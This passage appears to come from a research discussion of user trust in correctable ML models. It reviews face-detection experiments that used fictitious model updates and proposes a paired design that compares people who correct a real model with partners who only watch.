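Recent experiments on trust still don't include real corrections. In their 2025 face experiments, Pesenti and colleagues asked participants about their trust in a model, but the model was fictitious. Every participant could correct it, so there was no comparison with people who couldn't. Their average rating of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness was about 3.1 out of 7 in the single-session experiment and 3.4 in the two-session one.

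In the two-session experiment, the final ratings were nearly the same regardless of the model's accuracy in the first session. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. That would help people calibrate their trust after a real update, but it would also make a false announcement of an update more persuasive.

Participants' behaviour looked better calibrated than their ratings could show. In the single session, their boxes overlapped with the model's by 80% when the model was right and 18% when it was wrong. But participants could look for the face themselves, so they didn't have to trust the model. Trust matters more when checking a prediction is difficult or expensive.

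Researchers have a good reason to use fake updates. If corrections really improve the model, people may trust it more because it is better rather than because they corrected it. Honeycutt and colleagues criticise earlier studies for failing to separate these two causes.

Pairing participants would avoid this problem without deception. One person would correct a real model with a known confounder, while a partner would see the same predictions, explanations and updates but couldn't correct anything. Since the model is the same for both, any difference in trust between them would come from making the corrections. Both would then decide whether to rely on the model for new examples that they can't easily check, some with the confounder and some without. Comparing those decisions with the model's accuracy on each kind of example would show whose trust was better calibrated.
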